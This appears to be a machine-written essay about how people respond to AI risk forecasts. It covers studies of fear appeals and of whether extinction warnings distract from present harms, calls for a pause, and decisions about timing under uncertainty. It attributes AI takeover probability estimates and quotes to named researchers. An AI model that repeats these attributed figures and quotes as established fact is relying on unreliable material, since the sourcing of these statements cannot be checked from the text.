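An experiment can separate cause from correlation by frightening some randomly chosen people and not others. Most such experiments concern health. Researchers still argue about how well fear works, but *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to support telling people how to cope with a threat.

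There is much better evidence on how frightening messages affect what people say than on how they affect what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that these messages generally improved attitudes, intentions and the search for information. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared a tetanus flipchart with and without a frightening message and found no difference in vaccination.

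Fear can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The same article reports that frightening messages seem to work better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. This is discouraging for anyone trying to build support for an AI treaty, since a campaign would probably take years.

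Climate researchers have tested alarming messages on a much larger scale. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people in 63 countries to see one of several short messages about the climate or no message. It measured their beliefs, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and how much of a tedious task they would do to have real trees planted. The gloomy message increased sharing the most, but none of the messages increased the amount of the task people did, and several reduced it.

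Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so the climate results resemble the vaccination results, where fear had more effect on easy responses than on demanding ones. A later study used many of the same messages and gave the control group a passage from *Great Expectations*. Its title gives the main finding: *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* to help limit climate change. Decreasing psychological distance meant presenting climate change as an immediate, local threat and asking people to reflect on how it affected them. Alarming information is not among the successful approaches in the title. Making a danger feel close may therefore be more useful than making it feel terrible, although an approach that worked for floods and heatwaves might not work for a danger nobody has experienced.

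All these messages were also brief. Someone who spends months reading about AI risk and makes friends who worry about it may react quite differently from someone who reads a gloomy page in a survey.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Critics of AI forecasts often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

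In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

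The extinction headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, concern about present harms should have fallen. These were the changes compared with the control group:

| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
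|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

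Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in how much impact people thought present harms would have, which did not recur in the larger third study. That study's published figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a very mild distraction even if it were real.

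People also remained more worried about present harms than about extinction, whatever they read. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments are good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't immediately make the public care less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the donor who stopped buying malaria nets, because survey respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, while donors have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. Researchers would have to follow the budgets and agendas of governments and charities over several years to find out whether extinction warnings distract them.

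The group that read about AI's benefits could help test whether good news about AI makes people less worried about its harms. The published article focuses on distraction and doesn't report that comparison.

### Forecasters who call for a pause

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project concluded in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they responded by campaigning rather than giving up. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, because companies weren't on track to align such a system. They want the whole industry to pause and governments then to negotiate an international agreement.

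Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies race ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if companies press on as fast as they can.

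Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He argues that if they carry on and later slow down for safety, an adversary could steal the models or methods and race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He speaks as a private citizen and admits that few people share his view, but says a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

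In Witte's terms, this message describes a severe threat and proposes a specific action to people who could carry it out. Readers also don't have to believe that catastrophe is likely. Someone who gives a takeover a 10% chance can support Christiano's pause while expecting the year to pass safely.

Still, these calls are poor evidence that extraordinary forecasts make people act. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano were working on AI safety long before METR published its report on Anthropic, so their concern helped produce their forecasts as well as the other way round. We also hear mostly from people who stayed active, because someone who read the same forecasts, despaired and gave up is unlikely to have written about it.

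People who expect powerful AI soon also disagree about what to do. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's opinion that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would have to cooperate. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. They disagree mostly about which actions would work, and even knowing exactly when superintelligence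 will arrive wouldn't settle that.

Forecasters can also agree about what to do while expecting very different dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who thinks full automation is more likely to come around 2040, put the chance at about 20%. They agreed that society needs a sensible plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. Anyone who would insure a house against a 1% chance of fire should accept that a 20% chance justifies planning.

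### Dignity, pensions and the climate

Yudkowsky came closer than most to publicly giving up. In April 2022 he published a post called *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, partly as an April Fools' joke. He wrote that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had failed to solve alignment and that humanity was almost certain to die. He suggested that people therefore try to help humanity die with more dignity.

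This sounds like fatalism, but Yudkowsky defined dignity as an improvement in the chance of survival, measured by how many times the odds double:

dignity gained = log₂(odds of survival after ÷ odds before)

Each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one unit of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% gains about one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. By this measure, a person who sees almost no hope can achieve as much as anyone else, which may keep her working. But it would be a terrible way to choose between projects, because going from 50% to 67% saves about seventeen times as many lives on average as going from 1% to 2%.

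Yudkowsky also warned readers against desperate or unethical schemes. Pessimism didn't stop him and Nate Soares, the institute's president, from campaigning. Their later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

In 2025 Soares told *The Atlantic* that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around by the time he would retire. Someone who skipped saving $10,000 a year from the age of 35 to 40 would give up about $187,000 at 65, assuming a 5% annual return after inflation. If the world ended before then, she would lose nothing and would have had another $50,000 to spend or give away. Savings would also matter little if AI made everyone rich, so she would only have to be sure of some enormous change, not specifically of doom, to justify her choice.

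Most people who gave catastrophe a 50% chance would still want to save for retirement, since being poor at 80 is much worse than having slightly less to spend at 38. Not saving therefore makes sense only for someone with very confident beliefs. Such a person can be fatalistic about the world he will retire into and still spend his working life trying to change it. If no catastrophe comes, at least he bears most of the loss himself.

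At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world wouldn't meet its climate goals anyway because it wasn't organised to do so, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". His remark combines fatalism about climate policy with optimism about technology.

Schmidt's optimism could reasonably change some priorities. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of making clean energy extremely cheap by 2040. A slow research project that would pay off in 2045 is then worth about 60% less than it seemed. But it is still needed in the other 40% of cases, and cutting emissions now helps in all of them. Forecasters become complacent when they treat the 60% chance as a certainty. Schmidt also presents a choice between betting on AI and constraining it, but companies could build data centres and pay for the clean power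 to run them. Even if AI invents a better power plant, someone will have to build thousands of them before the problem is solved.

### Should anyone act on a flawed model?

After criticising the *AI 2027* timelines model, titotal warned that people were basing life decisions on what amounted to a shoddy toy model, recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and advised against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast was wrong.

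Defenders of acting on such forecasts reply that doing nothing is also a bet. A student who finishes an ordinary degree and enters an ordinary career is also relying on a model, one that assumes the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty. That model can't be checked for errors because nobody has written it down. Defenders also point out that far more people ignore AI forecasts than overreact to them, and that many of the reactions titotal worried about are modest. If a computer science student leaves university to work for an AI safety charity, and AI turns out to take decades, she can probably return to her degree.

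The reply is convincing for choices that are easy to reverse, but some of the common examples are hard to reverse. Postponing children for three years usually does little harm at 25 but may be irreversible at 39. Forecasts can also change faster than people can adjust their lives. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so someone who made a permanent decision after the first change could not have undone it after the second.

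A flawed model is a problem only if fixing it would change the decision. Suppose a researcher gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within three years. She can spend those years on emergency plans for AI companies or on training new researchers. She scores how much each would reduce the risk in each case:

| Work | If AI comes within three years (20%) | If AI comes later (80%) | Average |
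|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Training researchers | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

She should write the emergency plans, even though she thinks they will probably turn out to be the less useful choice. This is the main reason some people plan for short AI timelines they consider unlikely. They argue that few people are working on the problem now, so each person matters more, and that AI built in a hurry would be more dangerous. They can also target their work better if AI arrives soon, because less will have changed by then.

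To find out how much her forecast matters, she can calculate the probability p at which the two kinds of work are equally good:

10p + 1(1 − p) = 3(1 − p), so p = 1/6 ≈ 17%

If every forecast she takes seriously is above 17%, errors in the models shouldn't affect her choice. At 20% she is close to the threshold, so titotal's warning applies, because correcting one bug could move her forecast below it. The scores can reverse the decision just as easily, though people argue about them much less than about AI dates. If training researchers were worth 4 instead of 3 in the later case, it would average 3.2 and become the better choice.

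Planning for short timelines can also lead people to undervalue work that grows over time. If a researcher trains five people and each of them trains five more, she may have helped to produce a whole field ten years later. A book or a new organisation may take five years to have much influence, but a 20% chance that AI arrives first reduces its expected value by only about a fifth. By 2035 there could also be different political leaders, different leading companies and perhaps mass unemployment, so a plan tailored to the present government may be useless.

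One person usually has to choose what to work on, but a community would do better to divide the work, even if its members all agree on the forecast. If a hundred researchers all make the calculation in the table, all hundred will write emergency plans, and the last twenty will add very little to what the first eighty have done. Dividing the work is hard in policy, because someone who allies herself with the current administration to get quick results can't always start again with the next one.

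For governments, the dispute is also about whether overreacting or underreacting would be worse. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be very unlikely to forget about it forever, so a mistaken pause would mostly delay it. This is a strong argument if the danger is anywhere near as large as Christiano thinks. But a delay would still harm people, such as patients who die before AI finds a treatment, and a false alarm could make the public less willing to heed the next warning.

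Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it either assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027 or has no fallback in case AI takes longer. Campaigners for a pause need such a fallback too. Christiano estimates about a 90% chance that AIs won't take over in the next year. If the public hears only that he predicted a takeover, a year without one will look like a failed prediction, even though he thought a takeover that soon was unlikely.
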